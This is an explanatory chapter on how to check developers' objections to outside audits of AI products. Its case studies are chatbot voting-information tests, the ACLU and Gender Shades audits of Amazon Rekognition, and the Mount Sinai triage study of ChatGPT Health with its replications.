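Meta and Google were right about their own chatbots. The stock replies weren't very informative, but they were not false. The six answers are more convincing than such a small sample would normally be, because the same reply to every voting question suggests a rule in the software. Otherwise they would prove little, since even a chatbot that fails a third of the time has nearly a one-in-eleven chance of passing all six.

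The retest was less favorable to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both chatbots correctly answered the Texas hat question, which both models had got wrong through the API. On registration in Nevada, ChatGPT failed to mention that voters can register on election day. Claude mentioned it but added a link to a website that didn't exist. Both companies had promised that their chatbots would send voters to an official or vetted site, and neither chatbot did. The January test had found no such links in GPT-4's answers, but that was weak evidence because OpenAI had made its promise for ChatGPT. The retest used ChatGPT itself, so it was much better evidence. Anthropic blamed "a couple of bugs" for the delay to its pop-up, and OpenAI did not comment.

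A fairer or larger retest could avoid some weaknesses in this design. The reporters chose questions that had produced inaccurate answers in January, so the chatbots could easily look better than the APIs but could hardly look worse. The reporters had also sent those questions to the companies the month before, so a developer could have fixed only those six answers. That is unlikely to explain Meta AI's and Gemini's results, though, because their replies were uniform.

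The models also differed. The API test used GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the free chatbots were ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude's better answers could therefore come from the newer model or from the software around it. A newer model cannot explain ChatGPT's better answers, because ChatGPT 3.5 ran on an older model than GPT-4. Voters mainly need the chatbot's answers to be right, but anyone assessing whether consumer safeguards work also needs to know why the answers were better.

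In mid-March, Proof News asked the five models the original questions again through their APIs and rated 52% of the answers inaccurate, almost the same as in January. Llama 2 again described a text-message voting service that does not exist. Meta repeated that Llama 2 was for developers, this time citing Proof News' own retest of Meta AI as evidence. By then the two sides' claims were compatible, because the API results held for the models that other companies were building into their products but not for Meta AI or Gemini.

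Even that conclusion soon became outdated. Google's success in the 2024 retest depended on its chatbot refusing to discuss voting. By September 2026, as Nix reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026), Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were all starting to answer more questions about the midterms.

### The October 2026 voting test

The voting test that Dewey Square Group ran for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good was much larger. Gardner (2026) announced the test's second interim report on 26 October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. By then the researchers had analysed 151,872 answers about 63 close races. They took their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions, so the questions at least resembled what people type into a search engine.

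The 13.9% of voting-logistics answers that were wrong or outdated came from an October sample, and the rate varied widely between products. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Bot Mutiny describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them could have missed the chance to register.

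Anthropic's objection that the API may have bypassed some of Claude's safeguards could well matter. A model that doesn't search the web has to answer from its training data, which may predate this year's deadlines. In its own tests before the midterms, Anthropic found that two Claude models searched the web on 92% and 95% of election prompts. If the non-profit's API requests did not allow web searches, it tested something quite unlike the consumer chatbot. Answers in the report averaged about ten citations across all the chatbots, which shows that many of them were searching, but Gardner's announcement gives no separate count for Claude. Anthropic's figures don't settle the point either, because a chatbot can search the web and still report the wrong date.

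The objection also affects only part of the finding. Even if Claude's consumer version made no mistakes, the overall error rate would fall from 13.9% to about 9%, assuming each of the seven chatbots supplied the same number of voting answers. The figures for Copilot and ChatGPT would not change. It is a stronger objection to the ranking of the chatbots. If Claude's answers came through an API and a rival's came from its consumer website, comparing them would repeat the flaw in Stanford's first comparison.

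The non-profit's internal finding that Claude's API and web answers were comparable is more trustworthy the more answers it compared. If it sent 50 voting questions through each route, and a third of the API answers and a fifth of the web answers were wrong, the margin of error on that 13-point difference would be about 17 points. An honest analyst could then call the two routes comparable and miss a real improvement on the web. With 300 questions per route, the margin would be about 7 points, small enough to detect the improvement. Both margins would be somewhat smaller if the two routes tended to fail on the same questions. The comparison also has to cover voting logistics specifically, since the one-in-three figure concerns only those questions.

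Anthropic's objection is worth taking seriously because the 2024 Meta AI result showed that an election safeguard can replace bad answers altogether. General comparisons of the API and the web version count against the objection. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary test questions was slightly higher through the API on average. The dispute therefore depends on whether a working election safeguard kept the wrong deadlines from Claude's web users. The non-profit's paired answers would be the best available evidence. Gardner promised the full methodology with the final report.

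Many voters were using Claude.ai. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations there on Election Day were about elections or voting, and that most people wanted information such as how to register. This supports the company's view that the consumer chatbot is the one to test, and an error there would reach many voters. But models can also affect voters who don't use them directly. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that journalists, election officials and campaigns now use these models in their work, and that social media platforms use them to check facts and moderate posts. Audits should test both direct and indirect use, and report a separate figure for each.

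Auditors can avoid the dispute by testing the consumer product from the start. States United did this in its study of ChatGPT and Google's AI search, and specified that it used a free ChatGPT account. This approach limited the study's scale. Its main round in early 2026 collected 402 answers, a tiny fraction of what Dewey Square Group collected.

### How to check the objection

The right product to test is the one used by the people the finding is about. Because names like "ChatGPT" and "Westlaw" are too vague, the description should specify the exact product, whether people use it through a website, an app or another company's software, and whether their accounts are free or paid. The developer's advertising and usage figures can help identify it. If these people use two products, the auditor needs two findings or a narrower claim.

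The next question is who controlled access to that product. An auditor who used an API for convenience when a free account was available bears more of the blame than one whom the developer turned away. Auditors should request access in writing, with dates, so that they can produce the requests when the developer objects. A developer who objects that the auditor tested the wrong product should be ready to give access to the right one, as Thomson Reuters eventually did. If it refuses, the finding about the tested product stands, and readers shouldn't assume that the other product's unknown error rate is zero.

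The next step is to put the same questions to the right product. If the developer says it has already done so, as Meta did, it should be asked for the questions and the full answers. A good retest includes questions that the first product answered well, since it can't detect new failures without them. It tests both products within the same few days, and the graders don't know which product gave each answer. The auditor should also withhold some questions from the developer until the retest is over.

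In the invented health chatbot example, the auditor found 30% of answers unsafe on the public website. Suppose the developer replies that patients use a version inside a hospital's app, and the auditor sends the same 40 scenarios through the app. On the assumptions used earlier for paired tests, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points. If the app fails 27% of the time, the retest has found no clear difference and gives no good reason to think the app is safer. If it fails 8% of the time, the developer was right that patients get something safer, and the auditor should publish the 8% as prominently as the 30%. If it fails 45% of the time, the developer was right that the app differs from the website, but its objection has left it in a worse position, as happened to Thomson Reuters.

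## Check the settings and the version

An auditor can test the right product and still set it up in a way the developer advises against. Objections of this kind dominated the dispute over Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, from 2018 to 2020. Two outside audits criticised the service, which Amazon was marketing to police. One tested how well it matched faces and the other how well it told men from women, so an objection that weakens one audit may not affect the other.

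### The ACLU's test of face matching

Face matching compares a photograph with a database of photographs. Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score from 0 to 100, and the customer chooses the threshold for a match.

Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, describes a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which was campaigning against police use of face recognition. The ACLU loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs into Amazon's Rekognition and searched them for the face of every member of Congress, keeping the default threshold of 80%. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition matched 28 of the 535 members to photographs of other people.

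That is 5% of the members. The software compared 13.4 million pairs of faces and got only about two in a million wrong, but a larger database would lead to more members being falsely matched. At the same error rate, a search of 250,000 photographs would falsely match about 40% of them. An audit of face matching therefore needs to report the size of the database as well as the threshold.

Snow also reports that people of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress. That is 11 of the 28, so Rekognition falsely matched about 10% of the members of colour and 4% of the white members. If race made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in only one or two tests out of 100. Gizmodo used the wrong denominator and reported an error rate of 39% for non-white members, nearly four times the true figure.

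### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The other audit grew out of Gender Shades, a study by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru. In May 2017 they tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The software classified photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries as male or female. The group had roughly equal numbers of men and women and of darker- and lighter-skinned people. The auditors sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them in February 2018.

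In August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto retested the three companies on the same photographs and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The table gives the share of faces that each company's software assigned to the wrong gender.

| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
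| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |

In 2018, no company's error rate for lighter-skinned men was above about 0.5%, and Amazon's was zero. VentureBeat reported that Amazon's Rekognition mistook women overall for men 19% of the time. Chance does not explain Amazon's 31% error rate for darker-skinned women. The photographs included 271 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error is about 5.5 points.

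### The 99% threshold

On the day the ACLU's test came out, Amazon replied that an 80% threshold was acceptable for pictures of "hot dogs, chairs" and the like, but not for identifying people (The Washington Times, 2018). A day later, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), wrote in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) that 80% suited many general uses but that police should use at least 99%. He added that police almost always used Rekognition to narrow the list of possible matches, and that people then judged the results.

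The ACLU replied that 80% was the only default and that Amazon had made no effort to ask what the customer was using Rekognition for. It also published a picture from Amazon's website that showed an 80% score in an example of face verification. So Amazon's advice was less clear than Wood suggested. According to BuzzFeed News, the company recommended 95% just after the test and changed this to 99% for police work a day later. An auditor should save the developer's documentation on the day of the test, since the advice may change once the results are public.

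The ACLU could probably have answered the objection without running a new test. Rekognition returns a score with each match, so the ACLU could have counted how many of the 28 false matches scored 99 or more. In its reply, the ACLU gave no such count and argued instead that face recognition would be dangerous in police hands at any threshold. That may be right, but an accuracy test can't settle it. Anyone who saves the scores from a test at 80% can work out the result for every higher threshold, but a test at 99% leaves out the matches that score between 80 and 99.

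Wood also objected that a database of arrest photographs might be unrepresentative and distort the results. Gizmodo answered that police search this kind of database. The setting Amazon criticised therefore made the test more realistic. If arrest photographs disproportionately show darker-skinned people, and that produces more false matches for darker-skinned members of Congress, the same will happen in police searches.

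### Recommended settings and actual settings

A test at the developer's recommended setting is a good way to answer a claim about what a system can do. If someone says that Rekognition cannot tell members of Congress from people in arrest photographs, a test with no false matches at the 99% confidence threshold is strong evidence against the claim. But a claim that police get false matches from Rekognition has to be tested at the setting that police use.

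The ACLU had said that its test resembled the way the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon used Rekognition. In early 2019 a spokesperson for the office told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," a remark quoted in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that Amazon had helped the county build a tool that returned a ranked list of the closest faces, however low their scores.

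With a tool like that, a search for someone who is not in the database always returns a list of wrong people, whereas 507 of the 535 searches in the ACLU's test correctly returned nobody. The ACLU's threshold, which Amazon called far too low, was therefore stricter than the one Amazon's police customer used.

The sheriff's office later said that it treated the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions. A wrong match that an officer dismisses does much less harm than one that triggers an automatic alert. The ACLU's 5% is therefore not an estimate of how often police pursued the wrong person. That estimate would require police records of how many searches officers ran, which leads they followed and how many of those leads were wrong.

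Amazon defended the sheriff's office as a good example of police use and said that nobody had complained in two years. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since people may never learn that a search pointed to them. Amazon had also dismissed the ACLU's test for using an 80% threshold, and it undercut that rebuttal by praising a customer that used no threshold. POGO adds that Amazon had privately encouraged police to use lower thresholds for investigative work. When this came out, the company first defended the advice, then went back to saying that police should not use lower thresholds.

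Amazon only recommended the 99% threshold, though it could have made it a condition of sale, as Gizmodo pointed out. AWS still lets the customer choose. Its October 2024 service card for Rekognition, a public description of the product, gives 95 as an example threshold for checking identities and 80 for sorting photographs. Buolamwini cited research by the standards agency NIST showing that users of this kind of software often keep the default. The default is therefore worth testing even when the developer advises against using it.

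Ideally, an auditor reports results at the default setting, the recommended one and the one customers actually use. A journalist can ask customers which setting they use, as Gizmodo did, and public-records requests can help with government agencies. The ACLU used one to obtain a message in which an analyst in another Oregon county called Rekognition's documentation "very lacking or wrong". If customers won't say, the auditor should put the tested setting in the headline finding. "Rekognition falsely matched 28 members of Congress at its default threshold" would have been harder to attack than the ACLU's headline, which didn't mention the threshold.

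### Amazon's objections to the second audit

Wood (2019), in *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*, called Raji and Buolamwini's January 2019 results misleading. His main objection was that they had tested "facial analysis", which guesses a person's gender, instead of "facial recognition", which finds a person in a database. Rekognition offered the two as separate tools, and Wood said results for one could not prove anything about the other.

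This objection is largely correct about measurement, and the auditors had invited it by writing that they aimed to expose weaknesses in "facial recognition products". A 31% error rate at guessing gender does not mean that Rekognition matches 31% of darker-skinned women to the wrong person. But Amazon sold the gender tool too, and the finding about that tool doesn't depend on face matching. Buolamwini noted that police can use gender to narrow a search, in which case a wrong guess could exclude the right person. Despite its limits, the ACLU's test had already found a racial gap in Rekognition's face matching.

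Twenty-six researchers then defended the audit in an open letter and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. They included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. POGO later counted more than 70 signatories. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, the researchers argued that the two functions are related and that bias in one is a reason to worry about the other. Their argument is a good reason to test face matching for the same gap, but it can't replace that test.

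Wood also complained that the paper did not state its confidence threshold. IBM's experience suggests that the threshold can matter a lot. IBM ran its own version of the Gender Shades test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, against the auditors' 17%. IBM had counted only answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the auditors had accepted whichever gender scored higher. IBM's method leaves the hardest faces out of the denominator, so its error rate should be reported with the share of faces for which the software gave no usable answer. Buolamwini pointed out that software can also give wrong answers with high confidence.

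Amazon objected that the auditors had not tested the version it launched in November 2018. The auditors ran their test in August, before that launch, but they could have retested Amazon before publishing in January. Buolamwini replied that some customers continue to use old versions and asked how many had switched. The objection deserves some weight because the audit itself shows that updates can greatly reduce errors. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5% between the two tests. Amazon may have made a similar improvement, and running the same photographs through the November version would have shown whether it had.

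Amazon cited its own tests. Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing* reports that the company checked 12,000 images of people from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in how accurately Rekognition identified gender. The sample was large enough to reveal a gap of 31 points if it included enough darker-skinned women. Buolamwini objected that Amazon had not published the make-up of the sample, and the open letter added that ethnicity is a poor stand-in for skin type. Amazon's result could differ from the auditors' because of the photographs, the new version or the threshold, and no one can tell which from its summary.

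Wood told FedScoop (*Study finds biases in Amazon Rekognition’s facial analysis tool*) that Amazon had also tested face matching. The company compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a set of a million images at the 99% threshold and, he said, found "exactly zero" false matches. This supports the claim that a high threshold greatly reduces false matches. If Amazon searched for as many people as the ACLU did, the rule of three puts the true rate of false matches below about 0.6% of searches. The result would be more useful alongside the share of correct matches that Rekognition missed at that threshold.

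### The NIST study

In December 2019 NIST published a study that directly tested face matching by 189 algorithms from most of the industry. When the software compared two photographs to check whether they showed the same person, false positive rates for Asian and African-American faces were 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. NIST regularly found the highest rates among African-American women.

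Amazon did not submit Rekognition for the study. Wood had argued in January that NIST's test suited a simple model that could run in isolation, whereas Rekognition combined several models and data-processing systems. He offered to help NIST improve the test. The study supports the researchers' general warning that racial gaps extend to face matching, but it provides no error rate for Rekognition. The range from 10 to 100 is also too wide to guess where Rekognition would have fallen.

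AWS's service card says that iBeta, an outside laboratory with NIST accreditation, later tested Rekognition on high-quality identity photographs at a threshold of 95. In the worst-scoring of six groups defined by skin tone and gender, Rekognition correctly rejected 99.99988% of pairs that showed different people, an error rate of 1.2 per million pairs. Searching the ACLU's 25,000 arrest photographs means comparing each face with all of them, so if the same rate applied, about 3% of searches would still return a false match. The true figure for a mixed database could well be lower, since this rate comes from the worst-scoring group, but blurry police images could push it higher.

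### Amazon's moratorium on police use

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reported in May 2021 that the company had extended the moratorium until further notice. The timing of the original moratorium suggests that the protests were the immediate cause, though the audits had already made police use controversial. Microsoft and IBM also restricted sales to police in June 2020. Both had greatly improved their results on the Gender Shades test by then, but people still disagreed about whether police should have the technology.

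The moratorium was still in force in the service terms AWS published on 11 May 2026, but it is narrower than the original announcement sounded. It covers only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and it exempts searches for missing people. The earliest archived copy of the terms in which Computer Weekly found the limit to criminal investigations is from 26 June 2020, about two weeks after the announcement (*Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*).

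In January 2024, the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition. The disclosure did not mention face recognition, and Amazon said that nothing in it showed a breach. When Computer Weekly followed up by asking whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, Amazon mentioned only police departments. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*, a former employee has also claimed in a UK lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition's face recognition to British law enforcement, which the company denies.

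The terms also require any law enforcement agency that uses face comparison in criminal investigations to disclose that use publicly and to have a trained person examine the evidence before the agency takes action that could affect someone's civil liberties. These rules do not set a minimum threshold. The 99% threshold that Amazon used to dismiss the ACLU's test is still advice, and AWS warns that even a 99% score does not guarantee a correct match.

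The ACLU had wanted Congress to impose a moratorium by law. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that lawmakers were trying again in September 2026, with a bill that would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems.

### The companies that accepted the first audit

IBM, Microsoft and Megvii responded to Gender Shades very differently from Amazon. IBM released a new version 66 days after the auditors contacted it, and the other two followed within about six months. By August 2018 the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 percentage points for IBM, 19 for Microsoft and 30 for Megvii's Face++, though all three still did worst on that group. The same photographs now gave much better results, so the companies could not defend the original results by saying that darker skin is simply harder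 to photograph well.

The audit very probably contributed to these improvements, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. How much it contributed is harder to say. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, both did badly in 2018, and FedScoop therefore described them as "a kind of control group". But nobody had tested them in 2017, so their error rates could have been falling as well, and Raji and Buolamwini accept that their data can't show how fast the two companies were improving. The auditors also didn't choose them at random. They picked Kairos because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades, so the first audit had probably influenced it too.

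The lower error rates may also overstate how much the software improved on most people's faces. The auditors had not given the companies the photographs by August 2018, but they had explained in their paper how to assemble a similar set, so a company could have tuned its software to official portraits of politicians without doing as well on other faces. Testing the updated software on a new set of photographs would have checked for this.

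## Check whether the test resembles real use

An auditor can test the right product at its normal settings and still use it in a way that ordinary people don't. The objection that a test doesn't resemble real use is harder to check than one about the product or its settings, because real use includes who asks, how they word the question, what form of answer they expect and whether they reply to it. OpenAI raised this objection in early 2026 against a study of ChatGPT Health, its health chatbot. Another research team later varied the wording and the answer format separately, and its results did not fully support either side.

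### The Mount Sinai triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a dedicated part of ChatGPT where users can connect their health data. Two days after the launch, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 23 February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

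The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, making 60 vignettes (short descriptions of a patient). One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as laboratory results. Each vignette had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care. Five team members sent the resulting 960 messages to ChatGPT Health, each in a new conversation. They used its website, so nobody could object that they had tested an API.

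Every message told the chatbot to rely only on the information it contained and to choose one letter:

- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The chatbot also had to write a short explanation and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. Three physicians on the team had used clinical guidelines to decide the correct letters, and they agreed closely with each other. Half the vignettes had one correct letter, and the other half had two acceptable ones, such as C or D.

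ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed, and this was the result that made the news. It also sent patients to a doctor in 65% of answers about problems they could have monitored at home.

### The 64 answers behind the 52%

Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as their single correct answer. These four describe two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

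| Vignette | Answers that under-triaged the patient |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| DKA, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 (52%) |

All 33 wrong answers were C, and 28 of them were about the asthma patient. Healthcare Brew (2026) nevertheless described the 52% as a share of cases, and the headline of Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) generalized it to medical emergencies. The data shows only that ChatGPT Health gave the wrong letter in 88% of its answers about one asthma attack and 16% about one case of DKA.

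For these four vignettes, the margin of error on the 52% is about 8 points. For emergencies in general, it is about 39 points either way, because answers to the same vignette are so similar that the design effect reduces the 64 answers to about six independent ones. Even that margin is optimistic with only two patients.

The team later tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health correctly chose D in all 128 answers. Adding these to the original 64 answers would lower the under-triage rate from 52% (33 of 64) to 17% (33 of 192). The lower rate is no better an estimate for all emergencies, because the team picked these four as classic cases, but it shows how much the rate depends on the choice of patients.

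### What the peer reviewers objected to

The peer review file that *Nature Medicine* published with the study shows that two of the three reviewers questioned the study's realism before OpenAI did. One wrote that consumers' messages are typically long and unstructured, and that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. Another did not think the prompts resembled what a patient would write. This reviewer also worried that making the chatbot reply with a letter would hide the hedging in a normal answer, and suggested letting it answer freely and converting its answers to the four levels afterwards.

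The authors kept the letters. They had designed the study partly to find out whether a patient's race or sex changed the advice. Identical wording and a fixed answer format suit that purpose, because any difference must then come from the patient's description. This design is much weaker for estimating how often the chatbot fails real patients. The authors acknowledged that "no prompt sensitivity analyses were performed", so they could not know whether another format would have changed the rate.

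They did add the forced letter to the study's limitations and present the work as a "stress test". The published title also no longer includes the phrase "Under-triage in consumer-facing artificial intelligence", which a reviewer had found too general. In the second round, the reviewer who had asked for free answers pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and that 960 answers did not amount to 960 tests because most of the variations hardly affected the chatbot's advice.

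A peer review file like this one is worth reading before the developer's rebuttal, because the reviewers had no product to defend and the authors had to answer them in writing.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the research but told Medical Economics that it did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The company had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for assessing a case from a single message. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026), the spokesperson said that follow-up questions can change the risk assessment, and that only a limited group of users had access so far. Pulse Today also reported that OpenAI continuously updates the model.

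Advice on how urgently to see a doctor was part of what OpenAI had promised from ChatGPT Health, so its statement that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" does little to answer the study. OpenAI said at launch that the product was designed to judge "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", and emergency referral is one of the main themes of HealthBench, the company's own set of health tests.

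People probably ask about emergencies too. According to OpenAI figures from January, cited by Medical Economics, more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, and about seven in ten of those conversations happen outside clinic hours. Someone who has been wheezing for 12 hours but can still talk is more likely to wonder whether to go to hospital than someone having a stroke, who may well call an ambulance, as the reviewer said. ChatGPT Health did worst on the wheezing patient.

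The point about follow-up questions is much stronger, since the test didn't allow them. But OpenAI offered no results from longer conversations, so its reply gave good reason to doubt the 52% figure without any evidence that the true figure was lower.

The reply also answers some of the study's findings better than others. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a suicide crisis line's number when a user describes thoughts of self-harm, and it should not need a second message from the user to do so. The team tested this with 14 vignettes about suicidal patients, and the banner appeared for only four. In three scenarios the patient had thought of a specific method, yet the banner appeared for only one of the six vignettes based on them.

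In one of those scenarios, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when it also contained normal laboratory results. Few people who write about suicide will include laboratory results, so the version without them better reflects real use.

### What happens when real people ask

An Oxford study, also in *Nature Medicine*, came closer to the conversations OpenAI had in mind. The researchers gave participants medical scenarios and asked them to consult a chatbot. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, reports that afterwards only 43% of participants chose the right next step, such as going to the emergency department or staying at home. Two participants described the same life-threatening headache in slightly different words. The chatbot told the one who called it the worst headache ever to go to the emergency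 department, and told the other to take aspirin and stay at home.

UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* explains that the models did well when tested alone, but their accuracy on the same scenarios dropped sharply when people supplied the information, partly because people left things out or misread the first answer. So a more realistic test can produce a worse result than an artificial one.

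OpenAI told Riddle that the Oxford study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. That is a fair objection to the 43% figure. A newer model might also ask better questions that draw out what people forget to mention, but someone would have to test that with people.

The Mount Sinai team argued that its error rate was probably a lower bound, because real patients' messages are less complete and less clear than its vignettes. The Oxford results make this plausible but don't prove it, because the Mount Sinai study didn't let ChatGPT Health ask for missing facts and the Oxford study tested different models.

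### The March replication

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera posted the first version of a replication in March 2026, under a title that began *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They gave five leading models 17 scenarios, once in an exam format like Mount Sinai's and once as messages a patient might write. The models scored 6.4 percentage points higher on the patient-style messages. The main problem seemed to be that the exam format required them to answer with a letter. In one comparison, three of the models scored between 0% and 24% when they had to choose a letter and 100% when they could answer in their own words.

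The experiment changed several things at once, so its support for OpenAI was weaker than it first looked. The patient-style version removed both the system prompt and the answer format, and some of its messages left out measurements included in the exam version. The scenarios were also new, written by language models under a physician's direction. Any of these changes could have produced the 6.4 points, and the result did not show how the models would handle Mount Sinai's own patients.

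### The same 60 vignettes in four formats

The team then ran a much closer replication, reported in the October version of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). They gave the 60 vignettes that the Mount Sinai team had released to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They rewrote each vignette as a patient might tell it but kept every medical fact, and a physician checked the rewrites. They also varied whether the model had to choose a letter or could answer freely. Two language models acted as judges and converted the free answers into letters.

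| Wording | Answer format | Correct triage, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai's | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Mount Sinai's | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

(The second row comes from one run per model and the others from two.)

The March result had reversed. The most natural format, a patient's message with a free answer, now scored slightly worse than the original exam format. Free answers to the original wording lowered the score by about one point, and patients' wording with a letter answer raised it by nearly three. The loss appeared only when the two changes were combined, so the team had to test all four combinations to find it. Claude Opus lost 9.2 points between the original format and the most natural one, while three of the six models changed by less than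 one point.

The difference was much larger on the emergencies, and the 50% in the last row is almost the same as Mount Sinai's figure. But this part of the replication uses the original's four vignettes, so it has the same weakness. The results are good evidence that the format affects the score on these two patients, but they can't support much of a conclusion about emergencies in general. The team's significance tests for the overall scores also treat answers about the same patient as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

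### Why free answers scored worse

All the free answers that counted as under-triage had received a C, so the judges never found a model telling an emergency patient to wait for weeks. The answers were also more urgent than C's "within 24 to 48 hours" suggests. For the DKA patient with symptoms only, the models typically wrote that this looked like DKA. They told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them.

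The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. "Get seen today" is less urgent than D, so they scored it as C. When the same message required the models to answer with a letter, they chose D for this patient in all 12 runs.

For the DKA patient, the free answer may be just as safe as the letter. A patient who has DKA and follows the advice will either get a high reading or be unable to take one, and both lead to the emergency department. A patient who stops after "see a doctor today" may not get there. Someone with known type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading to hand, so leaving it out made the message less realistic, whatever the answer format.

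For the asthma patient with symptoms only, though, changing the format does not resolve the disagreement. The models never clearly recommended the emergency department in their free answers, and they chose D in only four of 12 runs with the original letter format. They usually advised seeing someone within hours, at an urgent care clinic or the emergency department.

The dispute over the asthma vignettes may be a disagreement between doctors. Ramaswamy told NBC News, in a remark that Medical Economics quotes, that any doctor would send the patient in one of them to the emergency department. The physician who audited the replication's scoring disagreed with the D label for the asthma pair and rated the advice as safe in 20 of 23 sampled answers. Three physicians and published guidelines supported Mount Sinai's position, while the opposing evidence came from one physician and a small sample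 chosen to include difficult cases. But the three physicians, who set the original labels, were also authors of the study. A panel of emergency doctors from outside both teams would be a better judge of the two asthma vignettes, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed their title to match the new results. "Not model capability" became "not only model capability", and "drives triage failure" became "shapes measured triage failure". They also withdrew the general claim that natural conversation rescues triage, because each format produced a new answer. A model that has to pick a letter may give different advice from one that writes a paragraph, so the gap between 21% and 50% could come partly from a real change in the advice and partly from the scoring, and their experiment can't separate the two.

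### What remains of the finding about ChatGPT Health

The replication tested six models through APIs rather than ChatGPT Health itself, which ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, in January, according to the Mount Sinai team's log. The product's hidden instructions could also affect its performance. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues put a clinician-style triage instruction before the patients' messages, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90%, the highest in their paper. ChatGPT Health might therefore do better or worse than any of the models in the replication.

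Their 17% for the original format also isn't comparable to Mount Sinai's 52%, because they used only the plainest of the 16 variants, a white man with no one playing down his symptoms and nothing keeping him from care. In Mount Sinai's test, ChatGPT Health answered the four messages in that variant once each and under-triaged one, and four answers are too few for any comparison.

The letter format alone does not explain why ChatGPT Health did so badly on the asthma patient with measurements. The six models chose D for that patient in all 12 runs with the original format, while ChatGPT Health chose it in three of 16. The difference must come from something else, such as the model, the product's instructions or the other 15 variants. Sending all 16 variants to the six models would show whether the variants were responsible.

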